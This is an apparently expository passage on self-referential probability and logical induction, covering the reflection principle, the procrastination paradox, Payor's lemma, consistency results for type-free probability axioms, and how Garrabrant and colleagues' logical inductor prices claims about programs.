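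Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to infinitely many sentences. It requires the set A to be non-empty, convex and compact. A is convex because averaging two coherent functions gives another coherent function, and it is compact because each function is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and any limit of coherent functions is coherent. The theorem also requires the functions that describe a given Pr to form a non-empty, convex set. This set is non-empty because T's axioms do not mention the new symbol, so we can take any model of T and interpret the symbol as Pr.

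The reflection principle uses open intervals to satisfy the theorem's remaining condition. This condition requires that if functions Pr₁, Pr₂, … approach Pr, functions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qₙ describes Prₙ, then Q describes Pr. Suppose Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Once n is large enough, Prₙ(φ) does too, so Qₙ gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does the limit Q. This argument would fail with closed intervals, because Pr(φ) could equal b while every Prₙ(φ) was slightly above b, and then no Qₙ would have to give "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" probability 1.

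Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a function that describes itself.

### What the reflection principle does not provide

The existence proof gives no way to calculate the probabilities, and no algorithm could calculate them, because the function is coherent over a rich theory. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* improves on this somewhat by constructing a function that an algorithm can approach in the limit. The algorithm's successive estimates of each probability converge on the right value, but in general nobody can tell how close the current estimate is, so an agent that has to decide today whether to install module B could not rely on it.

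Another limit is that a reasoner can satisfy the reflection principle without being able to believe that it does. Let C be the claim that Pr is coherent, gives T's theorems probability 1 and satisfies the reflection principle. We used C to derive that Pr(G) is 1, which means G is false. The reasoner can follow this derivation too, so it is certain that if C holds, G is false. But it is also certain of G, so it must give C probability 0, although C is true.

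*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents an impossibility result of this kind, but also notes that a reasoner can be certain of its own coherence if it does not also have to believe an internal version of the reflection principle. Something like the Löbian obstacle therefore remains, because the agent cannot believe the general principle that makes its self-knowledge reliable, even though it can prove the narrow facts that the counterexample to Löb's theorem required.

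The reflection principle also allows a serious planning error called the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because it expects a later version of itself to do it. MIRI described the paradox in 2014 when it announced a working paper on self-modifying agents. That paper cites a short report by Benja Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

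To see how the problem arises, suppose the machine needs one overhaul and it does not matter on which day. Let Later(n) be the claim that the overhaul takes place on some day after day n. The agent uses a function Pr that satisfies the reflection principle, and it overhauls the machine on day n exactly when Pr(Later(n)) is below 0.99. This seems reasonable, since there is no need to do today what will almost certainly happen later. But consider any two consecutive days, n and n + 1:

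1. Suppose Pr(Later(n + 1)) is below 0.99. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain of this.
2. The agent knows its own rule, so it is certain that it will overhaul the machine on day n + 1. Pr(Later(n)) is therefore 1.
3. Suppose instead that Pr(Later(n + 1)) is at least 0.99. An overhaul after day n + 1 is also an overhaul after day n, so Pr(Later(n)) is at least 0.99 too.
4. In both cases Pr(Later(n)) is at least 0.99, so the agent does not overhaul the machine on day n.

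This holds for every n, so the agent never overhauls the machine, although every day it is at least 99% sure that it will do so later.

The agent's probabilities are always coherent, so they correspond to distributions over models of T, some of which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, the overhaul can happen on a day with one of these extra numbers, a day that never comes. Exact proofs lead to a similar problem. A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, which Yudkowsky wrote up, shows that if each theory in an infinite chain proves the next one sound, the theories can hold only in models with such extra numbers. The theories can be consistent, but they are wrong about the ordinary numbers.

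*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows the same failure in a related construction, the reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Its answers can consistently imply that some agent will eventually press a certain button, even though none ever does.

A deadline would solve the problem in the overhaul case. If the last possible day is day 1,000, then Later(1000) has probability 0, so the agent acts on day 1,000 at the latest. But an agent meant to hand over to an unlimited series of successors has no last day. When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 result, he wrote that it did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

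### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is not always unwelcome. It is the reason why two copies of FairBot cooperate, so a reasoner that escapes the theorem by using probabilities also loses this way of cooperating. Payor, who also proposed the chocolate example, found a related result with a much shorter proof. *Payor's lemma* states that if a theory proves □(□P → P) → P, then it proves P. The proof is as follows:

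1. P → (□P → P), because an implication is true whenever its conclusion is.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□P → P) → P, by assumption.
4. □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. P, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem starts from the premise □P → P, which is line 4 here. Anyone who can prove Payor's premise can therefore prove Löb's premise and apply Löb's theorem instead, so Payor's lemma does not add any theorems to PA. Its advantage is that its proof uses no self-referential sentence like L and does not need inner necessitation, the condition that requires exact self-knowledge when we replace proofs with probabilities.

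Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, used this to give a probabilistic version. He replaces "P is provable" with "P has a probability above a fixed threshold". Any threshold between 0 and 1 will do, so we can again use Likely. He makes two assumptions about the agent's theory:

- If the theory proves P, it proves that Pr(P) = 1.
- If the theory proves P → Q, it proves that Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q).

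When Likely replaces □, line 2 follows from the second assumption. Line 1 is a theorem, so the theory proves that Likely(P) → P is at least as probable as P. This step loses no probability, unlike line 4 of Löb's proof. Line 5 follows from the first assumption, because a theorem has probability 1, which is above the threshold. The other lines use only ordinary logic. So if the theory proves Likely(Likely(P) → P) → P, it proves P.

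Yudhister Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, applies this to cooperation between programs. (He is not the Kumar who worked on HOL.) Suppose three programs require confidence levels of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 before they cooperate, and let E be the claim that all three cooperate. Each program cooperates if its probability for the sentence Likely(E) → E reaches its own level. So if the probability of this sentence is at least 0.99, the level required by the most cautious program, then E is true. This implication is the premise of the probabilistic lemma, so the theory proves that all three programs cooperate.

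Like the theorem about FairBot, this works because the programs act on their own conclusions, so it would not help the agent check module B.

Demski was not sure that his assumptions were consistent when added to a theory that can talk about its own probabilities. Kumar claimed that they were, because both hold for the functions in the 2013 paper. He treated "the theory proves P" and "P has probability 1" as interchangeable. A commenter objected that they are not. The sentence G is a counterexample, since it has probability 1 under the reflection principle but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, though he stood by some of the intuitions behind it.

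A weaker version of his claim holds for a function that satisfies the reflection principle and gives probability 1 to its own coherence. In this version, "the function gives probability 1 to" replaces "the theory proves" throughout the lemma. Line 2 holds because the function gives probability 1 to its own coherence. Line 5 holds because, by the reflection principle, if a sentence has probability 1, so does the statement that its probability is above 0.99. So if Payor's premise has probability 1, P does too. But such a function also gives probability 1 to the false sentence G, so the programs may fail to cooperate even if the function gives probability 1 to their cooperation.

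### Which axioms are consistent together

*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024), a paper in philosophical logic, gives a firmer answer to the question of consistency. It studies theories in which a probability symbol can apply to sentences that contain the same symbol. The basic system, RKf, contains the arithmetic of the rational numbers and the usual rules for probabilities between 0 and 1, including the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It also has the rule that if RKf proves P, it proves Pr(P) = 1.

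RKf is consistent, and its theorems are true under an interpretation in the ordinary natural numbers. Demski's first assumption is one of RKf's rules. The second follows from the first and a result that Cieśliński and colleagues prove, that if P → Q has probability 1, then Q is at least as probable as P. They do not discuss Payor's lemma, but their results show that the two assumptions are consistent with each other and with the ordinary rules of probability.

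The consistency proof for RKf does not show that a reasoner could satisfy Demski's assumptions and the 2013 reflection principle together. The proof interprets probability as something close to truth and gives every sentence a probability of either 0 or 1. The reflection principle rules out such an interpretation because it requires the sentence H to have a probability of exactly 0.3.

Stronger claims about self-knowledge quickly lead to contradictions. Each of the following is inconsistent with RKf if one adds it as an axiom for all sentences P:

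- If Pr(P) = 1, then Pr("Pr(P) = 1") = 1.
- If Pr(P) < 1, then Pr("Pr(P) < 1") = 1.
- If Pr("Pr(P) < 1") = 1, then Pr(P) < 1.

The second of these is a special case of the 2013 reflection principle, which some functions do satisfy. Adding it as an axiom is different, because an axiom is also a theorem, so RKf's rule makes the reasoner certain of it. As we saw with the claim C, a reasoner can satisfy the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it does. One axiom about self-knowledge, the converse of the first, is safe to add: if the reasoner is certain that it is certain of P, then it is certain of P.

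Cieśliński and colleagues also tried adding countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. The rule seems to help with the procrastinating agent, because it rules out being nearly certain of an overhaul on some day while giving each particular day probability 0. The resulting system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which means that for some property, it proves of each individual number that it has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. The system therefore cannot be true of the ordinary numbers, and Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction.

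Another of their results is close to Löb's theorem. RKf gives probability 1 to each sentence that it proves, but no consistent extension of RKf can prove that every sentence the extension proves has probability 1. Suppose an extension S proved "if S proves P, then Pr(P) = 1" for every P. S proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves Pr(0 = 1) = 0. S would then prove that it does not prove 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S would be inconsistent.

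A conditional version might escape this. Cieśliński and colleagues ask whether a consistent extension of RKf could prove that, for every P, the probability of P *given that the system proves P* is 1, whenever this conditional probability is defined. As far as they know, the question is open. Such a system would give probability 0 to the statement that it proves 0 = 1, since no evidence can raise the probability of 0 = 1 above 0. It would therefore give probability 1 to its own consistency without having proved it, which is roughly the attitude an agent would want towards its own proofs.

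Trust in a successor's probabilities raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that your present probability for P, given that your future probability for P will be a, should be a. Critics object that you might expect to take a drug that will make you confident you can fly, and should not trust that confidence now. To avoid this objection, one can apply the principle to a single moment:

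Pr(P given that Pr(P) = a) = a, whenever Pr("Pr(P) = a") is not 0.

Van Fraassen regarded this part as uncontroversial, but it is inconsistent with RKf. Let P be G, which is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If the reasoner gave any positive probability to "Pr(G) = 1", the principle would require it to be certain of G on the supposition that Pr(G) = 1. But G is false on that supposition, so the reasoner must give "Pr(G) = 1" probability 0, which makes it certain of G. This argument is a proof in the system that Pr(G) = 1, so RKf's rule requires the reasoner to be certain that Pr(G) = 1, contradicting the probability 0 it had to give that statement.

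The problem returns when the principle concerns the agent's future probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues show that if an agent's probabilities obey RKf and van Fraassen's principle and will not change before some later time, the agent cannot be certain that they will not change. They also report that Catrin Campbell-Moore refuted a version in which the agent learns only that its future probability lies in some closed interval. An agent therefore cannot defer to a successor's probabilities on every sentence, even when the successor reasons exactly as the agent does.

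Campbell-Moore, in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), proposes another way to keep claims about self-knowledge. Her language has a truth predicate as well as a probability symbol, and some sentences in it have a range of probabilities instead of a single value. She argues that we should state principles of self-knowledge using the truth predicate, which makes them consistent. Each principle then connects the truth of one statement about probability with the probability that another is true.

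Even a consistent theory of self-referential probability may not help with an untested program. One of RKf's axioms gives each purely mathematical sentence probability 1 if it is true, and therefore 0 if it is false. The functions in the 2013 paper are coherent, so they also assign probability 0 or 1 to any claim about what module B returns for a reading of 7.

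## How logical induction works

Coherent probabilities leave no room for doubt about a program that the agent has not yet run, so logical induction does not require coherence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains from the agent's probabilities while risking only a limited loss. They prove that an algorithm can meet this condition and that its probabilities become coherent in the limit.

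### The deductive process and the prices

Time passes in days, numbered from 1. Each day a theorem prover extends its list of proved sentences, and the reasoner outputs its current probabilities.

The theorem prover is called the deductive process. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow. If the only way to prove what B returns for a reading of 7 is to write out a run of a million steps, the answer will appear only after day one million.

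The reasoner's probability for a sentence is also the price of a share in that sentence. A share is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. If the price of "B(7) ≤ 100" is 0.75, anyone may buy a share from the reasoner or sell one to it for 0.75.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the prices as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. They want the numbers written out because it is hard to say what a reasoner already knows. For example, most people know how to tell whether a sum of ones is even, but if the sum is long, they have to count the ones first. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner has worked out from what it could work out with more time.

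### Traders

A trader is a strategy for betting against these prices. For each day n, it produces a list of sentences and a formula for each. The formula takes the prices up to and including day n and returns the number of shares to buy, or to sell if negative. A trader can sell shares it does not own, in which case it receives the price immediately and owes 1 if the sentence is true.

For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. It buys the cheaper one and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with that number equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.50, it buys a tenth of a share at 0.40 and sells a tenth of a share at 0.50. Whether φ is true or false, the payouts cancel out and the trader keeps 0.01.

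This trader makes no prediction about φ. It can improve the prices just by correcting one kind of inconsistency, whereas many methods for combining expert advice require every expert to make predictions.

Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning that they produce their formulas for day n in time polynomial in n. The formulas must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices causes only a tiny change in the order. To ensure this, Garrabrant and colleagues build the formulas from prices and rational numbers using only addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and division by a number that is at least 1. The algorithm that sets the prices depends on this continuity.

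### What counts as exploiting the prices

On any day, a trader may hold shares in many sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. To judge how well it is doing, we value its holdings in every *world* that is still plausible that day. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of words such as "and", "or" and "not".

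This test is weak because it treats a sentence beginning with "for every x" as a single unit. On an early day, a plausible world may therefore make "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" true and "B(7) ≤ 100" false. That world stops being plausible once the deductive process has proved that the general claim implies the particular one.

A trader's worth in a world is its cash, plus 1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true in that world, minus 1 for each such share it has sold. The trader *exploits* the prices if its worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all worlds plausible on those days.

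Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.50 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.50, and in the worst plausible world its nine shares are worth nothing. From day 10 onwards the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is 5 ahead on day 10 and gains another 0.50 each day after that. The trader exploits the prices because it is never down by more than 4.50 and its gains have no limit.

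A trader can exploit the prices even if none of the sentences it buys shares in is ever proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once the deductive process has proved "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader has made a profit of at least 5. In an early draft of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues described a share as a note that pays out if its sentence is proved. If only such payments counted, this trader would never receive anything.

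### The criterion and the Dutch book argument

A sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A computable sequence that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

The criterion is a weaker version of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's classical argument for the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. According to the argument, a rational reasoner should never accept a Dutch book, and only someone whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability can be sure of avoiding one.

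This asks too much of a reasoner with limited time. As Ellery Eells pointed out, a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't in order to take the reasoner's money. Suppose you give a probability of one in ten to the claim that a far digit of pi is a 7, and a bookie has calculated that it is a 3. The bookie can sell you, for 0.10, a share that is certain to be worth nothing. One in ten was still a sensible probability, even though you lost money.

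The logical induction criterion allows for this by considering only bookies whose strategies run in polynomial time, and by letting the reasoner lose money to them as long as the losses do not grow without limit. As Yuan puts it, a bookie cannot win arbitrarily large amounts unless it is willing to take on arbitrarily large risks.

Since limited losses do not matter, the criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on only finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero.

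Still, the criterion has many consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to be computable and to have prices that efficient traders cannot exploit. Its other ten desirable properties follow from these two. Informally, this is because any efficient method for spotting a pattern among mathematical truths can be turned into a trader, and that trader would exploit the prices if they never came to reflect the pattern.

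In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield argued that mathematicians' beliefs about conjectures depend heavily on analogies between subjects. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that a logical inductor will learn an analogy if there is an efficient way to list pairs of statements, one from each subject, that usually have the same truth value. The commenter Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but offered a broader argument. If mathematicians have some procedure for making good guesses before they have a proof, then presumably an efficient program could use that procedure to trade, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the guesses. This argument depends on the assumption that such a program exists.

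### Two sentences that cannot both be true

Let prg be a slow program, and suppose that on some day the sentence "prg(7) = 0" is priced at 0.70 and "prg(7) = 1" at 0.60. A program returns only one output, so at most one of these sentences is true. A trader sells one share of each and receives 1.30. If prg(7) is 0 or 1, the trader owes 1 and keeps 0.30. If prg(7) is anything else, the trader owes nothing and keeps the 1.30. The trader makes a profit either way, without any information about what prg computes.

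This profit may not count immediately. A world in which both sentences are true remains plausible until the deductive process rules it out. In that world the trader owes 2 and is down 0.70. Ruling it out usually does not require running prg on 7, because the proof can use the general fact that a run has only one output. Once the proof appears, the trader is at least 0.30 ahead in every plausible world.

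A single profit of 0.30 does not break the criterion. But the same trade is available for other inputs. On day n, consider the pair of sentences "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1". Both are easy to write down, however long prg takes to run. Suppose that the two prices add up to more than 1.30 on infinitely many days. A trader can then do the following:

1. Wait for a day on which the prices of that day's pair add up to more than 1.30, and sell one share of each sentence.
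2. Wait until no plausible world makes both sentences true.
3. Go back to step 1.

The trader has only one unsettled pair at a time, so it never risks more than 0.70. Each completed round adds at least 0.30, so its profit grows without limit as the rounds continue. The trader therefore exploits the prices, which cannot happen to a logical inductor. So a logical inductor can let the two prices add up to more than 1.30 on only finitely many days.

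The same argument works for any threshold above 1. With a threshold of 1.01, the trader gains only 0.01 per round, but its total gains are still unlimited. The prices of "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" on day n therefore add up to at most 1, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is true even if prg(n) takes vastly longer than n days to run, so the prices must reflect that the two sentences cannot both be true even when they do not show which one is true.

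The real trader is slightly more complicated. Its trades must change continuously with prices, so it might sell nothing when the prices add up to 1.29, half a share of each sentence at 1.295, and a full share at 1.30. Because it may not have time to check everything the deductive process has proved so far, it runs that process for a limited number of steps each day. It may therefore be late to detect that a pair is settled, but it always does so eventually and loses no money from the delay.

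The choice to check the nth pair on day n is also arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why for lists of theorems in their early draft. If a list is efficiently computable, so are the list of its even-numbered members and the list of its odd-numbered members. A logical inductor must eventually keep up with both lists, which means handling two new sentences a day. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of sentences a day, and to pairs of sentences.

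### How the algorithm sets its prices

To show that prices satisfying the criterion exist, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficiently computable traders into a single trading firm, then choose each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. No general method can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm instead lists every combination of a program and a polynomial. To get a trader's orders for day n, it runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid set of orders in that time, the algorithm uses them; otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains all efficient traders and no others.

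Some of these traders could lose without limit, and their losses could cancel out another trader's unlimited gains. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could take it over budget in some plausible world. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of 5 has already lost 3 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose 4 in that world, the algorithm halves the order, because the trader has only 2 left there. A trader that has already lost its whole budget in some plausible world has to stop trading.

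A trader that exploits the prices has bounded possible losses, so some whole-number budget always exceeds them and does not affect its trades. That budget is not known in advance, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of 1, another with a budget of 2, and so on.

The firm's order is a weighted sum of the orders of all these copies. The copy of trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and trader number k does not start until day k. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but those with large enough budgets all place the same orders, so the algorithm can add up their weights in one step. The firm can lose at most the sum of each copy's budget multiplied by its weight, which is 2.

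Suppose trader number 3 can exploit the prices with a budget of 4. Its weight in the firm is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. Unlimited gains divided by 128 are still unlimited, and all the other copies together cannot lose more than 2. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the firm does too. The algorithm therefore only has to set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

On each day n, it finds prices at which the firm's order could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world, so the firm's total gains can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The firm therefore does not exploit the prices, and so no efficient trader does.

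### Why suitable prices exist

Suppose the firm contains only two traders, both betting on the same sentence. The first buys when the price is below 0.80 and sells when it is above, and the second does the same around 0.50. Each trader's order is proportional to the gap between the price and its threshold, and the first trader has twice the weight of the second. At a price of 0.70, the first trader's gap is 0.10 and the second's is 0.20, so after weighting, the first buys exactly as much as the second sells. The firm's net order is zero, so it cannot gain.

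With many traders and many sentences, the existence of such prices is less obvious. The proof takes a set of trial prices for the sentences the firm trades that day and adjusts them. If the firm would buy shares in a sentence, we add the number of shares to the price. If it would sell, we subtract the number. We then replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. (Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the proof only needs the price to move in the right direction.)

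If the firm trades two sentences, their prices are the coordinates of a point in a square, or in a cube if it trades three, and so on. The adjustment maps each point in this region to a point in the same region, and it is continuous because the traders' formulas are continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that such a map leaves at least one point unmoved, so there are prices that the adjustment does not change.

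At these prices the firm cannot gain anything. If it buys shares in a sentence, their price must already be 1, because the adjustment would raise any lower price. A share bought at 1 can never make a profit. If the firm sells shares in a sentence, the price must already be 0, so it receives nothing for them. Its net order for every other sentence is zero.

The exact prices may be irrational numbers, which the algorithm could not write down. But the firm's possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point keep the gain below 2⁻ⁿ. The algorithm tries one set of rational prices after another until it finds a suitable one. It can check each set in finite time because only the truth values of the sentences in the firm's order affect the result.

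This procedure does not use the meaning of any sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that the algorithm receives only a stream of facts from the theorem prover, such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". It learns about arithmetic if the theorem prover works in PA, or about sets if the prover works in set theory.

The search would fail without continuity. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.60 and sells one share when it is 0.60 or higher. Below 0.60, it could gain more than 0.40 if the sentence is true. At 0.60 or higher, it could gain at least 0.60 if the sentence is false. No price keeps its possible gain small. Oscar Cunningham gives a similar example in a comment on Yuan's post, and explains that the trader must switch from buying to selling gradually within a small price interval. For example, it could buy one share at 0.59, sell one at 0.61, and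 change its order steadily in between. It places no order at 0.60, so the algorithm can use that price.

The reflection principle handled a similar jump by leaving a reasoner slightly unsure of its own probabilities. In logical induction, traders cannot respond to prices with perfect precision, which also lets the algorithm price sentences that refer to their own price.

### What happens to the prices in the limit

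The price of every sentence converges. Suppose instead that the price of φ fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 0.40 and sell it the next time the price rose above 0.60, gaining at least 0.20 per cycle. It would never own more than one share, so its losses would be limited, and it would exploit the prices. The same argument applies to any two levels, and a price that never converged would have to keep crossing some pair of levels.

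The limit of one share is essential because a trader that bought 10 shares, sold them, then bought 100, then 1,000, would make money on every cycle, but its possible losses would also grow without limit, so it would not exploit the prices. The trader's trades must also vary continuously with the price. It can start buying at 0.45 and own a full share by the time the price reaches 0.40, then start selling at 0.55 and own nothing by 0.60. It still makes at least 0.10 per cycle, which is enough to exploit the prices.

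Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to prove that the limiting prices are coherent. By a result of Gaifman's, they only need to prove three things about these prices:

- If PA proves φ, the limiting price of φ is 1.
- If PA refutes φ, the limiting price of φ is 0.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices.

Suppose PA proves φ but the price of φ settles at 0.90. After some day, the proof has appeared and the price stays below 0.95. A trader that buys one share every day from then on gains at least 0.05 per share in every plausible world. The trader does not have to compute when to start, because for every possible starting day there is a trader with that day written into its program. The criterion requires that none of these traders exploit the prices. If PA refutes φ but the price of φ settles above 0, a trader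 can sell shares in the same way.

For the rule about sums, suppose the price of "B(7) = 40" settles at 0.30, the price of "B(7) = 140" at 0.20, and the price of "B(7) is 40 or 140" at 0.60. A trader can buy one share of each single claim for 0.50 in total and sell one share of the combined claim for 0.60. Once the deductive process has established that the single claims can't both be true, the shares cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 0.10. It can do this every day, so the limiting prices must satisfy the rule.

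A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence approached 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. Since PA never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which these shares are worth 1 each. The trader's possible gains are therefore unlimited, so it exploits the prices even though it may never receive any money. A trader that sells shares rules out a limiting price of 1 in the same way.

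These results imply that the price of "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" approaches 1 if PA proves the claim and 0 if B breaks the bound on some input. If B never breaks the bound but PA cannot prove this, the price settles somewhere between 0 and 1.

The agent cannot wait for the limit, however, and these proofs don't show how close today's price is to the final one. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 also becomes coherent in the limit, so this property is not unique to logical induction. Getting only the theorems right is even easier, since a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change this to 1 when a proof appears. Such a reasoner would provide no useful information about module B until the theorem prover found a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of a logical inductor is that it gives reasonable probabilities much earlier.

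## What a logical inductor learns about programs

Suppose the agent now runs a logical inductor over PA and looks up the prices of claims about module B. B is quick on small readings, but its running time grows so fast with the size of the reading that the agent cannot find B(n) for large n by running it. The agent can still write down the sentence "B(n) ≤ 100" almost immediately.

### Claims that each have a proof

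If B keeps the bound, PA proves "B(n) ≤ 100" for each n, because the record of the run on n can serve as a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues' *provability induction* theorem covers this case. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, which is a list whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the sequence instead consists of sentences that PA refutes, the prices approach 0.

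So after some day, the price of "B(n) ≤ 100" on day n is always above 0.99, and the same holds for any other level below 1. This is true even if the proof of the nth claim does not appear until day 2ⁿ or much later. PA also does not need to prove that B keeps the bound on all readings, as long as it proves each claim separately.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of "B(n) ≤ 100" on day n were below 0.95 for infinitely many n. A trader could then do the following:

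1. Wait for a day n on which the price of "B(n) ≤ 100" is below 0.95, and buy one share.
2. Wait until the deductive process has proved the claim, so that the share is worth 1 in every plausible world.
3. Go back to step 1.

The trader never risks more than 0.95, and it gains at least 0.05 per round, so it exploits the prices. Its profits may come very slowly. If the nth proof appears on day 2ⁿ, a share bought on day 10 pays off on day 1,024, and a share bought on day 1,024 pays off on day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. But the criterion depends only on whether the gains have a limit, and they do not. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to make the proof easy and that a cleverer one would profit faster.

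The trader can bet on B without checking that B keeps the bound. The algorithm's list of traders also includes one that always bets against B, and if B does keep the bound, only the trader that bets on B can keep making money.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one long before he could prove it. A logical inductor's confidence also lasts, so for large n, the price of "B(n) ≤ 100" stays close to 1 on every day from day n onwards.

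However, provability induction does not constrain the price of any particular claim on the list. Suppose B exceeds 100 on the reading 5,000 and on no other. If we replace the 5,000th claim with "0 = 0", we have a list of theorems again, so the prices of the other claims still approach 1. But the price of "B(5000) ≤ 100" on day 5,000 could be 0.99. The claim's price has to approach 0 on later days, but it may not do so until the deductive process has refuted the claim.

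The prices do come to reflect failures that follow a simple pattern. If B exceeds 100 on exactly the powers of 2, the claims about those readings form an efficiently computable list of refutable sentences, so the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0 as n grows.

The prices also come to reflect relationships between programs. Suppose B returns 0 on reading n whenever a self-test reports an error on n. Then the price of "B(n) = 0" on day n will be at least as high as the price of "the self-test reports an error on n", apart from a discrepancy that shrinks to zero. Similarly, if exactly three of seven claims about each reading are true, their prices will add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

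### Programs that may never stop

We have assumed that B returns a setting for every reading, but a program can also get stuck in a loop and run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about how a logical inductor prices such claims. Each concerns an efficiently computable list of programs and inputs:

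- If every program on the list halts on its input, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches 1.
- If PA proves of each program that it never halts, this price approaches 0.
- If none of the programs halts, whether or not PA can prove it, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f.

All three follow from provability induction. If a program halts, the record of its run proves it. If it has not halted after f(n) steps, the record of those steps proves that. f(n) can be astronomically large because the sentence only has to contain the definition of f.

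A reasoner could satisfy the first result alone by giving every sentence probability 1, so the result matters only because the logical inductor's probabilities also satisfy the other two.

Suppose that, because of a bug, B never returns a setting for any reading, and that PA cannot prove this. The price of "B halts on 7" then does not approach 0. But the price on day n of "B returns a setting for n within 10ⁿ steps" does approach 0, so the agent learns not to wait for an answer. For a controller, this is more useful than knowing whether B ever halts, because a setting that arrives too late cannot help the machine.

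These results do not solve the halting problem, because they only describe what happens to prices in the long run and do not give a day by which the price for a particular program is right. A solution would need a rule that turns prices into correct verdicts, and no computable rule can do this for every program. For example, the rule might be to conclude that a program never halts as soon as the price of the claim that it halts is below 0.01 on any day after day 1,000. The prices are computable, so we can write a program q that calculates the price of "q halts" day by day and halts as soon as the price meets this condition. If the condition is ever met, q halts and the verdict is wrong. If it is never met, q runs forever and the rule never gives a verdict. The same argument applies to every other computable rule.

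### Failures without a pattern

Sometimes nobody can predict which claims of a given kind are true. For example, about one in ten claims that a far digit of pi is a 7 are true, but nobody can predict which ones.

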